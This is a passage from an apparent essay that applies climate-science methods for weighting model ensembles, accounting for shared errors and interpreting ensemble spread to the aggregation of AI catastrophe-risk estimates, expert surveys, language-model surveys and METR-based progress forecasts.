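(2.0 + 2.4 + 3.0 + 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 4.6) / 4 = 3.0 °C

Most related models are not exact copies. The table shows what happens if the fifth model also projects 4.6 °C but its simulation of today's climate is some distance from the original's.

| Distance between the two hot models | Weight of each | Weight of the pair | Mean projection |
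|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 °C |
| 0.5σ | 0.56 | 1.12 | 3.05 °C |
| σ | 0.73 | 1.46 | 3.17 °C |
| 2σ | 0.98 | 1.96 | 3.31 °C |

The formula also handles models that have been run different numbers of times. Some centres run their model once, while others run it ten or more times from slightly different starting conditions. Knutti and his co-authors could use all the runs, because the formula treats runs of one model as near-duplicates and gives them roughly the weight of a single run in total. In their study of Arctic sea ice, the choice of this σ made little difference to the results.

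### How many models is an ensemble worth?

If the errors of n models are independent, average zero and have the same typical size, the expected squared error of their mean is 1/n of a single model's. When the errors are correlated, averaging helps less. If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the ensemble is worth only this many independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

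| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The effective number of models never exceeds 1/ρ, however many are added. Knutti's group estimated in 2009 that half of the typical temperature error would remain even with an infinite number of models. Half the error is a quarter of the squared error, which corresponds to the third of these correlations, so the whole ensemble can never be worth more than four independent models. In a 2017 paper, they warned that studies which treat models as independent and scattered around the truth produce much too narrow a range when the ensemble is large.

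The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, but real ensembles contain families of related models. In the example with the copied hot model, one pair out of ten has a correlation of 1 and, if the other errors are independent, the remaining nine have a correlation of 0. The average correlation is 0.1, so the formula gives an effective number of 3.6 models. That is correct for the plain mean of all five, but halving the weight of each of the two identical models raises the effective number to four, the number of distinct models. The effective number therefore depends on the weights as well as the models.

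A harder problem is that ρ describes the models' errors, so a researcher can't calculate it without knowing the truth for at least some past quantity. Similar results only suggest that the errors are correlated.

### Shared error or shared truth

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, an Australian research centre, says that whether agreement between models is a sign of robustness depends on how independent the models are. Climate scientists disagree about how to judge independence. Suppose the observed temperature somewhere is 15 °C. Two models simulate 15.1 and 15.2 °C, and two others simulate 18.1 and 18.2 °C. The distance within each pair is the same, so a formula based on S penalises both pairs equally. But the second pair looks much less independent, because two groups working separately could easily both get the right answer but would be unlikely to make the same 3 °C mistake.

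Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that two good models could lose weight just because both are close to reality. They could have avoided this by correlating the models' patterns, but a correlation would ignore how many degrees apart the models are. They thought the problem was small for the models they studied, because the typical model was much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other, but it would become more serious if the models got much better. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves have discussed more formal ways to define dependence, but Knutti's group saw no obvious way to apply them.

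According to Grusdt and colleagues, a 2019 review led by Gab Abramowitz argued that a model's distance from the observations should affect its independence weight. In the example above, the two accurate models would then lose less weight than the two inaccurate ones. Brunner's group saw an advantage in leaving the observations out of this weight. Readers can then tell whether a model lost weight because it was poor or because it resembled another.

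Researchers could avoid penalising models that agree independently by basing the weights on ancestry instead of results. Two models with no common code would then keep their full weights however similar their maps were. But groups don't always document what they borrowed, and Grusdt and her co-authors point out that even complete documentation wouldn't yield a single obvious definition of independence. Weighting by ancestry would also penalise members of a large family that behave quite differently from one another.

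Neither method accounts for why two models agree. If two groups represent clouds in entirely different ways and still get the same rainfall, their agreement should count for more. Someone has to examine the processes inside the models to recognise such cases.

Grusdt and her co-authors think that researchers who score the weighted ensemble as a whole can do without independence weights. They tested this on three pairs of models, adding as many as ten copies of one model in each pair. Two pairs were artificial, with about equal errors within each pair, and the third was real. When they scored each model separately, the model without copies lost weight steadily, down to about a tenth when the other had ten copies. When they scored the ensemble as a whole, the weight of the model without copies stayed the same. The copies divided the other model's share among themselves, and in any one set of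 plausible weights, a high weight for one copy meant a low weight for another.

The test is convincing for exact copies when there are plenty of observations, in this case maps of average temperature. But the method must start with an assumption about the weights. Grusdt and her co-authors initially expected each entry in the ensemble to have the same weight, so ten copies started with ten elevenths of the total, as under equal voting. The temperature data then brought their share back to about half. With little data, the copies would keep much of their extra weight, and with none they would keep all of it. Scoring the blend therefore can't replace independence weights for estimates of AI catastrophe, because there is no outcome to score it against.

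The distance S is of little use for AI either. Researchers can compare two climate models at thousands of places, so a match across the whole map is unlikely to be a coincidence. But an estimate of AI catastrophe is often a single number, and two such numbers can easily match by chance. The formula would treat Carlsmith's first estimate and the median answer in the 2023 survey as copies because both were about 5%, although they answered different questions. AI researchers would therefore have to rely mainly on ancestry to identify copies.

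### 241 language models

Kauk's survey of 241 language models is an extreme case of many similar answers from few sources. The models came from only 33 developers, and their answers, with a median of 10%, varied a fifth as much as those of the human researchers. The answers were also similar about the cause, which was loss of control over AI in 88% of them and almost never malicious use.

These models learned from large amounts of human writing, probably much of it the same. Kauk notes that this writing may have included the survey question and its published results. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of the explanations, and they may have relied on such sources in others without mentioning them.

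If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, their effective number is:

241 / (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2

If the errors in the 241 answers had a correlation of 0.1, the answers would count as about ten independent models, and at 0.9 they would count as hardly more than one. Nobody can measure the correlation, because nobody knows how far each answer is from the truth. But it would have to be extremely low for the answers to count as anything close to 241 independent models.

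The difference matters when someone combines these answers with others. In the earlier example of four estimates from 0.4% to 90%, adding 241 votes for 10% lowered the arithmetic mean from 26% to about 10%. If the language models get two votes, the mean is 21%. If they only repeat human estimates already in the ensemble, they should get no votes, and the mean stays at 26%.

Kauk found patterns that simple repetition doesn't obviously explain. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones, though their estimates were no higher. Kauk considers whether language models are beginning to understand their own abilities, which would give newer models better grounds for their estimates. But newer models may also agree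 more because they share more training data or because their developers shape their behaviour in similar ways.

He suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still give the same answers. This would be an unusually direct test of dependence, because nobody can make a human expert forget what other experts have said. If the answers stayed near 10%, they would no longer look copied from the polls, although they could still reflect other human writing about AI.

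### Simulated experts

Some researchers already use language models in place of human respondents. Murray and colleagues simulated five experts with the same language model, so all five had the same training data and blind spots. They are more like five runs of one climate model than five separate climate models.

In his study, Kauk asked each language model the question five times at each setting, because the answers varied by chance. On a scale from 0, where differences between models are pure chance, to 1, where they are entirely stable, a single set of answers scored 0.54 and the average of five scored 0.85. Repeating the question therefore measures more reliably what a model tends to answer. But if training has made a model underestimate a danger, it will do so in every run, and averaging will make the wrong answer more stable without correcting it.

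The human experts expected a larger increase in cybercrime losses than the simulated experts did, and adding another hundred simulated experts from the same language model would probably not have revealed the difference. Modellers should therefore give all the simulated experts from one language model a single vote between them. Using models from several developers would be better, but Kauk's results suggest that even models from 33 developers vary much less than one might hope.

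### Forecasts built on the same measurements

Many forecasts of AI progress also share a source, METR's measurements of the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The AI Futures Project uses them to forecast when AI will automate its own development, and in April 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a version of METR's measure. In June, the AI company Anthropic gave a figure of about four months in *When AI builds itself*, and concluded that in 2027 AI might be able to do tasks that take people weeks.

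Three organisations got almost the same growth rate, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they fitted curves to largely the same measurements. In March 2026, METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that a correction had cut the values for recent AI systems by up to 20%. Such an error affects every forecast that uses the data.

Suppose three forecasters all make the extrapolation described earlier, from 10-hour tasks to 1,000-hour ones with a doubling every four months. They all expect AI to automate research in about 27 months. If METR corrects the 10 hours to 8 and the doubling time stays the same, all three forecasts move to 28 months. If METR makes that correction but leaves the older values alone, a 64-fold increase over the past two years becomes a 51-fold increase, the doubling time rises from 4.0 to 4.2 months, and all three forecasts move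 to about 29 months.

A delay of two or three months is minor, but an undiscovered flaw could matter much more. For example, METR's tasks could turn out to be easier for AI than the messier work people do in their jobs. All three forecasts would then be badly wrong, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

Forecasters can still use METR's data, which may well be the best available, and sharing a source doesn't make their forecasts wrong. But anyone who combines those forecasts should count the shared data only once, and look for forecasts based on other evidence, such as companies' revenue or the speed at which AI spreads through the economy.

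Two risk models can also share a source for one step and nothing else. One author might use METR's trend and conclude that people will keep control of the resulting systems, while another uses the same trend and expects people to lose control. Treating the two models as copies would discard their disagreement about control. Independence weights therefore have the same problem as performance weights, and researchers should calculate them separately for each step.

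### Two clusters of experts

Human experts can copy one another too. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 AI experts to take a survey and got 111 responses. He asked respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements and looked for beliefs that tended to occur together.

The beliefs fell into two groups, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

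If most experts hold one of two packages of beliefs, 111 answers may contain much less information than 111 independent judgements. But the correlations between beliefs don't prove that experts copied one another. Some of the beliefs are connected by logic. For example, an AI that doesn't want anything has no reason to resist being turned off. Two people who reason carefully from the same starting point will arrive at the same package. Some of the correlations in Field's network may also be weak, since he included every statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25.

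The survey respondents' backgrounds and reading are better evidence of common ancestry. Most of the AI safety researchers, who made up about a tenth of the sample, came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, they averaged 1.29 on the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 2.93 for academics. Whether the programme taught them to reject the claim or attracted people who already did, they resemble several climate models from the same institution.

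Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the thesis that AI systems with different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field concludes that experts need a clearer introduction to such ideas. Concern could instead lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. But if many sceptics have never considered the argument, their answers don't amount to many independent rejections of it. The worried experts, too, may agree with one another because they have read the same work.

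Field's method has an advantage over surveys that ask only for a probability, because it gives a researcher nine answers per person to compare instead of one. A map of temperatures has the same advantage over a global average. A survey that asked for people's reasons, and where they first came across them, would be better still.

### Could anyone draw the family tree?

Parts of a family tree for AI risk models already exist. Jackson and colleagues trace the field to five research traditions, among them safety engineering, cybersecurity and the philosophical literature on catastrophic AI. The oldest landmark they describe is a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, which divided a complex failure into smaller events and gave each a probability. Murray and colleagues multiply factors very similar to those in a standard method for cybersecurity risk, which estimates how often attacks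 occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses are. The teams also overlap, since Murray is a co-author of the paper by Jackson and colleagues, which compares his team's approach with the rival one.

Tracing arguments is harder than tracing code. Borrowed code remains in the model, where others can find it, but an argument can pass between people in conversation, and both may later forget the exchange. Citations help, but authors also cite work they reject, and they may see someone else's probability before choosing their own and not mention it.

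Whether models share a truth or an error is also harder to settle for AI catastrophe than for climate. All climate models contain the equations for fluid motion, but nobody counts them as a single model, because experiments have tested those equations many times. Many arguments for AI catastrophe depend on instrumental convergence. Someone who thinks that thesis is obviously true will treat it like the equations for fluid motion, while a sceptic will treat it like a faulty cloud formula that spread from one model to the next. Climate scientists can compare a cloud formula with real clouds, but nobody can yet observe how a vastly superhuman AI behaves.

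To draw a useful tree, researchers would have to divide each model into steps. For each step, the model's author would list the data, earlier arguments and probabilities they had seen before choosing their own probabilities. The same rules would have to apply to sceptics. If several authors expect slow change because electricity spread slowly, they share an ancestor just as much as the forecasters who rely on METR. People from outside the main families should decide the boundaries between them.

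Their decision could change the answer. Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance of very powerful AI by 2035. Three of them use METR's data and answer 80%, and the other two use separate evidence and answer 40% and 50%. The plain mean is 66%. If the three form one family, the mean is:

(80% + 40% + 50%) / 3 ≈ 57%

But all five may have read each other's work for years, and someone might argue that they are one family. Family weighting would then give each a fifth of the weight, and the answer would return to 66%. The organisers should therefore publish results for several reasonable ways of dividing the tree, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice.

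Such a tree seems feasible for forecasts of AI progress and for models of cybercrime, because these mostly draw on written sources and numbers. It could keep researchers from counting one dataset three times, or counting a survey again whenever a language model repeats it. For arguments about losing control of AI, a tree could show where the ideas came from, but researchers would still have to decide whether people agree because an argument is good or because they learned it from each other.

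## What the spread of an ensemble measures

Once researchers have weighted their models and allowed for copies, they still need to know how far the truth could be from the average. The ensemble spread, which is how much the models' results differ from one another, is an obvious guide, but the same spread can mean a small or a large uncertainty depending on how the models relate to the truth.

### Is the truth at the centre, or just one more model?

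Suppose 30 models have an average climate sensitivity of 3.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, so that about two-thirds of them lie between 2.4 and 3.6 °C. On the truth-centred reading, each model equals the truth plus an independent error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors cancel as we add models, and the uncertainty in the mean is:

0.6 / √30 ≈ 0.11 °C

The climate scientists Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, contrast this with the statistically indistinguishable reading, on which the truth is like one more model from the same distribution. More models then show us more precisely where the middle of the distribution is, but the truth has no special reason to be there. Its typical distance from the mean is:

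0.6 × √(1 + 1/30) ≈ 0.61 °C

| Number of models | Uncertainty, truth-centred | Uncertainty, indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 °C | 0.63 °C |
| 30 | 0.11 °C | 0.61 °C |
| 120 | 0.05 °C | 0.60 °C |

With 30 models, the 90% range is about 2.8 to 3.2 °C on the truth-centred reading and 2.0 to 4.0 °C on the other.

In a 2010 blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, James Annan did a similar calculation with the real sensitivities of the CMIP3 models. The truth-centred reading gave a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.4 °C, which he called absurd. The indistinguishable reading gave 2.1 to 4.4 °C. He thought this range was reasonable, though partly by luck, because in such a small ensemble the ends of the range depend entirely on the outliers.

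The narrow range comes from counting how many models are above and below the truth. If each of 20 models is equally likely to be on either side, the number below is like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, which is between 7 and 13 about 88% of the time. Ranking the models by sensitivity, the truth therefore has about an 88% chance of lying between the 7th and 14th. If the truth is instead like one more model, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. Seven of those places are between the 7th and 14th models, so the chance is 33%.

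Annan gives several reasons to reject the truth-centred reading. Modellers don't know the truth, so they can't scatter their models evenly around it. If they could, they could get almost perfect predictions by averaging enough models, without learning anything new about the climate. And observations usually lie some way from the ensemble mean. One reader objected that this last point proves little, because natural fluctuations would move the observations away from the mean anyway. Annan replied that the comparisons mostly use long-term averages, in which fluctuations are small compared with the models' errors.

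In 2009, Knutti's group estimated that about half of the typical error in present-day temperature would remain even with infinitely many models. This allows a rough check of the two readings. On the truth-centred reading, no error should remain. On the indistinguishable reading, a model's squared error has two parts that are equal on average, one from the model's distance from the ensemble's centre and one from the truth's distance from it. Averaging removes only the first part, which leaves √(1/2), or 71%, of the typical error. The estimate of 50% is closer to 71% than to zero, but it suggests that the truth is somewhat nearer the centre than a typical model is.

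The indistinguishable reading also implies that correlated errors don't prove that modellers copied one another. When the truth is off-centre, every model's error includes the same offset, so even models with nothing in common have an expected error correlation of 0.5.

### Checking the spread with a rank histogram

In 2010 Annan and Hargreaves tested the indistinguishable reading with a rank histogram, a standard tool in weather forecasting. Suppose four models simulate average temperatures of 12, 13, 15 and 18 °C at one place, and the observed temperature is 14 °C. The observation is the third lowest of the five values, so its rank is 3. Researchers repeat this at many places and count how often each rank occurs. If the observation is like one more model, every rank should be about equally common.

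The invented counts below show what different ensembles might produce at 100 places.

| Ensemble | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread about right | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Spread too narrow | 38 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 38 |
| Spread too wide | 6 | 24 | 40 | 24 | 6 |
| Models mostly too warm | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

When the spread is too narrow, the observation often falls below or above every model's value, so its most common ranks are the lowest and highest, whereas an observation is usually near the middle when the spread is too wide.

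Annan and Hargreaves applied the test to the CMIP3 models' surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure at sea level. They used essentially the same observations that others had used to argue that the ensemble was inadequate. The histograms were nearly flat. The departures were statistically significant but small, and the observations fell most often in the middle ranks, so the spread was, if anything, too wide. Annan concluded that the worry about a narrow spread came from misunderstanding how ensembles normally behave. He considered equal weighting a reasonable starting point, which researchers could improve by weighting models for skill.

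Hargreaves (2011) describes the result more cautiously, saying that simple tests on the global scale don't reject the hypothesis that the truth is statistically indistinguishable from the models. This doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because an ensemble that is too narrow in the tropics and too wide near the poles could still produce a flat histogram when researchers count all the places together.

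The test also can't show whether the spread will be right in the future. Modellers have tuned their models to many of today's observations, which may be why the observations lie near the middle. A process that hardly matters now, such as the release of carbon from thawing soil, could add a lot of warming by 2100 and yet be missing from every model without affecting the histogram. Annan and Hargreaves both acknowledge that good results for the modern climate don't establish that the projections are reliable. Hargreaves also considered PMIP2, an ensemble of simulations of past climates, but it had too few models to give statistically significant results.

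### Why the truth may lie outside the range

The spread of an ensemble doesn't reveal a process that every model leaves out. Suppose our four models project 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.6 °C, and all of them omit something that would add 0.8 °C. Including it would raise the projections to 2.8, 3.2, 3.8 and 5.4 °C, but the difference between the lowest and the highest would still be 2.6 °C.

In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007), Stainforth, Allen and colleagues worry especially about such omissions because climate projections concern conditions nobody has observed. They compare the problem to visiting South Africa after a lifetime in Spain. The visitor might expect different speed limits but never imagine that people drive on the left. In 2007 many climate models lacked a carbon cycle and atmospheric chemistry. The researchers saw no sign that these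 processes would substantially reduce warming, and a growing number of ways they might increase it. Modellers have since added several of them, but they still work with similar computers and learn from the same textbooks, so their models may share other gaps.

Another reason is that modellers don't set out to cover everything that might happen. *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) uses Parker's description of an ensemble as "a collection of best guesses", and argues that best guesses aren't enough to cover the full range of uncertainty. If ten colleagues each give their best guess of how long it takes to drive to the airport, their answers might run from 50 to 60 minutes, even if they all know the drive could take 90 minutes on a bad day. If Knutti is right that modelling groups also prefer results close to everyone else's, the best guesses will be even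 closer together.

Researchers can find a much wider range when they deliberately vary a model's settings. Stainforth and his co-authors describe an experiment with 408 versions of one climate model, each with different settings. When carbon dioxide doubled, the change in eight-year average winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28% decrease to a 20% increase. Some of that range was due to chance. In another experiment, 49 runs that differed only in their starting conditions covered a range of about 17% in eight-year average winter rainfall. But the researchers had tried only some of the possible settings of a single model, so they expected further experiments to widen the range.

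They therefore call the range of an ensemble "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". If the models' results run from 2 to 4 °C, we should consider that whole range possible, and perhaps a wider one. They make an exception for global temperature, where much simpler models gave consistent results and so supported the complex ones.

### Why the range may also be too wide

The lower-bound argument assumes that every model in the ensemble represents something that could really happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* asks how scientists can tell that they can't rule out a result, and whether a result they can't rule out is a real possibility. A seriously defective model can widen the range without showing anything about the Earth. If researchers had good reason to discard the hottest of our four models, the gap between the coolest and hottest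 would shrink from 2.6 to 1.0 °C.

Stainforth and colleagues accept that researchers may exclude models that are much worse than the rest, or that can't represent the process behind their own result. But they think weighting the remaining models by their fit to observations is futile, because none of them fits well enough. Suppose one model is 5 standard errors from an observation and another is 7. If errors follow a bell curve, the odds in favour of the closer model are:

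exp((7² − 5²) / 2) ≈ 160,000 to 1

Yet the observation effectively rules out both models. Researchers can get more moderate weights by assuming larger errors, but Stainforth's group considers this misleading. Knutti and colleagues would reply that they don't treat a weight as the probability that a model is correct, and that they choose σ by testing how well the weighted range predicts other models. This testing guards well against giving one model nearly all the weight, but it doesn't help if all the models omit the same process.

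An ensemble can have both faults at once. A poor model may extend the upper end of the range while a shared omission makes every other model too cool. The two errors might cancel, but nobody could tell from the spread whether they had.

### Turning the spread into a probability

Climate scientists have sometimes treated the share of models that project an event as its probability. As Katzenberger and colleagues recount, Räisänen and Palmer used 17 models in 2001 to estimate the probability of particular climate events. This method works if the truth is statistically indistinguishable from the models. But Stephenson, Collins and colleagues point out in *Statistical problems in the probabilistic prediction of climate change* that climate models don't produce probabilities themselves, so scientists have to add assumptions to get them.

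Even a systematic experiment doesn't avoid this problem. Stainforth's group gives the example of a setting for how fast ice falls through clouds. Modellers could equally well use its inverse, which describes how long the ice stays there. Suppose the speed can be anything from 0.5 to 2, in some unit. If researchers sample the speed evenly, two-thirds of their models will have a speed above 1. If they instead sample the inverse evenly, which also runs from 0.5 to 2, only a third will, even though the physics and the range of speeds are the same.

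The same researchers suggest showing how well the best-fitting model for each possible outcome matches observations, instead of counting the models that project it. If 50 models project 3 °C and one projects 6 °C, the lone model gets as much attention as the best of the 50, provided it fits equally well.

Parker's *Whose Probabilities?* (2010) takes a middle position in the debate over turning ensemble results into probabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker has also argued that coarse estimates, such as the IPCC's, reflect the uncertainty better than precise ones.

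In its 2013 report, for example, the IPCC judged it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, that the real global temperature would fall within the range containing the middle 90% of the models. The chance of a result outside that range could therefore be as high as 34%, rather than the 10% the models alone would suggest. If we assume a bell curve and a probability of exactly 66%, the standard deviation has to be about 1.7 times as large as the models' spread suggests. A model range of 2 to 4 °C would then correspond to a 90% range of about 1.3 to 4.7 °C.

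In 2021 the IPCC instead narrowed the CMIP6 models' 90% range under very high emissions, from 2.9 °C wide to 2.4 °C, largely because of the hot models. Scientists had judged the spread too narrow in one report and too wide in the next, both times using information that the spread didn't contain.

### How blending narrows the range

Scientists can also make the range narrower without learning anything. In ensemble performance weighting, they look for sets of weights that make the average of the models match observations, and use the variation among the resulting averages to measure uncertainty. But an average can't lie outside the models, and most averages lie well inside them. Even if the scientists chose the weights at random and ignored the observations, the averages would vary less than the models do:

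standard deviation of averages = standard deviation of models / √(1 + c)

Here c measures how tightly the random weights cluster around equal values. The table shows the effect for 30 models with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C.

| Random weights | c | Standard deviation of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the weight on one model at a time | 0.06 | 0.58 °C |
| A few models share most of the weight | 1 | 0.42 °C |
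| Every possible set of weights equally likely | 30 | 0.11 °C |

Treating every set of weights as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives the same 0.11 °C as the truth-centred reading without any evidence that the models scatter around the truth.

Grusdt and colleagues measured this effect in the projections of 38 CMIP6 models under very high emissions, using weights like those in the middle row. The models' own 90% range was 1.26 to 1.56 times as wide as the range of the random averages, and 1.36 times as wide on average. Blending alone would therefore narrow a 3.0 °C range among the models to about 2.2 °C. The observations could account only for narrowing beyond that. Grusdt and colleagues recommend publishing the blended projections from before the observations were applied alongside the final ones, so that readers can see the difference.

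This problem affects averages of models, not schemes such as Knutti's that weight each model's own projection, but it could easily arise with AI estimates. The four invented probabilities from earlier, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 90%, have a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. If a researcher pooled them and treated every set of weights as equally likely, the pooled estimates would have a standard deviation of only 17 points. The researcher might present the smaller figure as the uncertainty about the risk, although the four people would disagree as much as before.

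### What the spread of AI estimates measures

The climate models in an ensemble all estimate the same quantities, whereas estimates of AI risk vary partly because researchers define catastrophe differently. One researcher's figure may be for a disaster that kills millions and another's for human extinction.

Some of the remaining spread comes from how researchers build their models. Jackson and colleagues warn that results become hard to compare when groups model the same scenario with different structures. One group might multiply the probabilities of the steps in a cyberattack, while another might also include defenders who respond to it. If the defenders stop nine attacks out of ten, the two estimates will differ tenfold even if both groups agree about what the AI can do. Jackson and colleagues consider such differences informative because they show which assumptions matter most. They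 are right, so the spread can help researchers decide what to study next, but it doesn't show how far either estimate is from the truth.

The spread also depends on who publishes an estimate. Suppose 10 out of 100 researchers think the risk is 30% and the other 90 think it is 1%, so the average is about 4%. If eight of the worried researchers publish an estimate but only nine of the others do, the average published estimate is about 15%. The bias could also go the other way, for instance if worried researchers kept quiet to avoid seeming alarmist. Climate ensembles have a selection problem too, but a modelling group usually submits its model regardless of how much warming it projects.

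The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how misleading the truth-centred reading could be. The mean of its 1,321 answers was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. If we assume a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the uncertainty in the mean is:

23 / √1,321 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

This gives a 90% range of about 15% to 17%, which is reasonable for the average opinion of AI researchers if those who answered resemble those who didn't. It isn't a range for the risk itself. Answers from another 10,000 researchers would narrow it further without anyone having learned more about AI.

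The indistinguishable reading would put the risk between 0% and 70%, which sounds more sensible, but it assumes that the answers resemble a true probability, perhaps the one a perfectly informed forecaster would give, and nobody can observe that. A rank histogram can't test this reading, because a catastrophe counts as 100% and its absence as 0%, so the outcome is always at one end of the estimates. Researchers could use rank histograms for forecasts of AI progress, which have many outcomes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI did better on several tests than most participants expected, so the outcomes would be bunched at the high end. This would be evidence of bias in forecasts of progress, but it wouldn't show whether the same people also underestimate the danger.

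### Models that cover only some of the scenarios

A single AI risk model can also give too narrow a range. Jackson and colleagues report that modellers have to choose a few scenarios from a vast number, so many current methods may give only lower bounds on the risk. Suppose five mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe have probabilities of 1%, 2%, 1%, 3% and 5%. The total risk is 12%, but a model that covers only the first two routes gives 3%. Its range might be 2% to 4%, far below the true figure, because the range covers only uncertainty about the included routes.

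If a second group models the same two routes, it may also arrive at 3%. That agreement would be good evidence about those two routes but none about the other three. Two groups could easily choose the same routes, because researchers tend to model what they have data for. Even for cyberattacks, where researchers have a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, Jackson and her co-authors say that coverage is incomplete and there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. They think such models can still help people find the most important routes or compare safety measures, but are less suitable for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound on the risk.

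This is a lower bound on the risk, whereas Stainforth and colleagues describe a lower bound on the width of the range of possible outcomes. It holds only if the partial model's estimates for the scenarios it includes aren't too high. If the 2% route had a probability of 0.1% and the other routes added almost no risk, the model's 3% would be an overestimate.

A model's range can also be too narrow because the model ignores correlations between its inputs. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attacks and the damage per attack each by either 1 or 3, with equal chances. Total damage then has a 1 in 4 chance of rising ninefold if the two multipliers are independent, but a 1 in 2 chance if they are always equal.

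| Increase in total losses | If the inputs are independent | If they always move together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| 3 times | 50% | 0% |
| 9 times | 25% | 50% |
| Average increase | 4 times | 5 times |

The assumption of independence halves the chance of the worst result and lowers the average, so the error affects the central estimate as well as the range. But modelling the connections is difficult, because ten inputs form 45 pairs, and someone has to estimate how closely the inputs in each pair are related.

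### Agreement, disagreement and confidence intervals

A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated uses. Pollsters can calculate this percentage because they know how they chose their respondents. Weather forecasters can check their intervals against thousands of past forecasts. Nobody chose the published AI estimates at random from a defined set of possible models, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against.

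A range of 0.4% to 90% therefore has no known probability of containing the true risk. It may be wider than the evidence justifies if one of the extreme estimates is based on a bad argument or a different question. The lower end may also be too high if people who consider the risk negligible never publish a number.

The philosopher Corey Dethier describes an apparent consensus in the literature that agreement among climate models does little to confirm claims about the future. How much agreement supports a claim depends on how likely the models would be to agree on it if it were false. Suppose we give a claim a 50% chance of being true, and the models have an 80% chance of agreeing on it if it is true. If a shared flaw gives them a 40% chance of agreeing on it when it is false, their agreement raises the probability that it is true to 67%. If that chance is only 4%, the probability rises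 to 95%.

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic. They think confidence should increase when models with different assumptions give similar results. The two views are compatible as long as the assumptions differ in relevant ways. Comparing a model based on company revenue with one based on METR's task measurements could expose errors in either model about the pace of AI progress. Comparing two hundred language models that all learned from the same surveys could not do this, nor could comparing ten risk models that all leave out the same scenarios. Dethier blames the reliance on agreement rather than the models, and expects scientists can learn more by using models in other ways.

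When the IPCC attached a percentage to a range of climate projections, it drew on what scientists knew about the models' faults and on evidence from outside the models. AI risk researchers who want to attach a percentage to a range of estimates should say what evidence it is based on. If they have none, they can still publish the range without a percentage.

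## Choosing a policy without settling the weights

A government that has only a range of estimates, with no probability attached, still has to decide whether to restrict the development of AI. If it waits for researchers to agree on how to weight their models, it is in effect choosing to keep the present rules. Some economists and climate scientists have therefore looked for ways to choose between policies without combining the models' estimates into one number.

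### Keeping every model that could be right

Manski, the economist who would prefer to stop combining climate models, studies partial identification, in which the data and the assumptions people find credible narrow a quantity to a set of values but not to a single one. Field's survey of AI experts, which got 111 responses from 1,090 invitations, can illustrate this. If 60% of the respondents agreed with some claim and we knew nothing about the 979 people who didn't answer, the share of all the invited experts who agree could be anything from 6% to 96%. Inviting ten times as many experts wouldn't narrow this range if the same fraction replied.

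We could get back to exactly 60% by assuming that the people who didn't answer think like those who did, but worried experts may have been keener to respond. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

Manski thinks climate models are only partially identified too, because nobody has been able to use the historical record to determine which is best. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, proposed keeping all the credible models and choosing a policy by a rule called minimax regret. Both of Manski's 2026 papers repeat this proposal, so they are not independent support for it.

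The three economists tried the rule on a simple integrated assessment model, which combines the climate with the world economy and compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. Manski recounts that in 2022 they added uncertainty about the discount rate, which determines how much future costs count today. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $370 at a rate of 1% a year and about $8 at 5%. He acknowledges that their model left out other important uncertainties, such as how much damage a given amount of warming would do.

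### The largest regret

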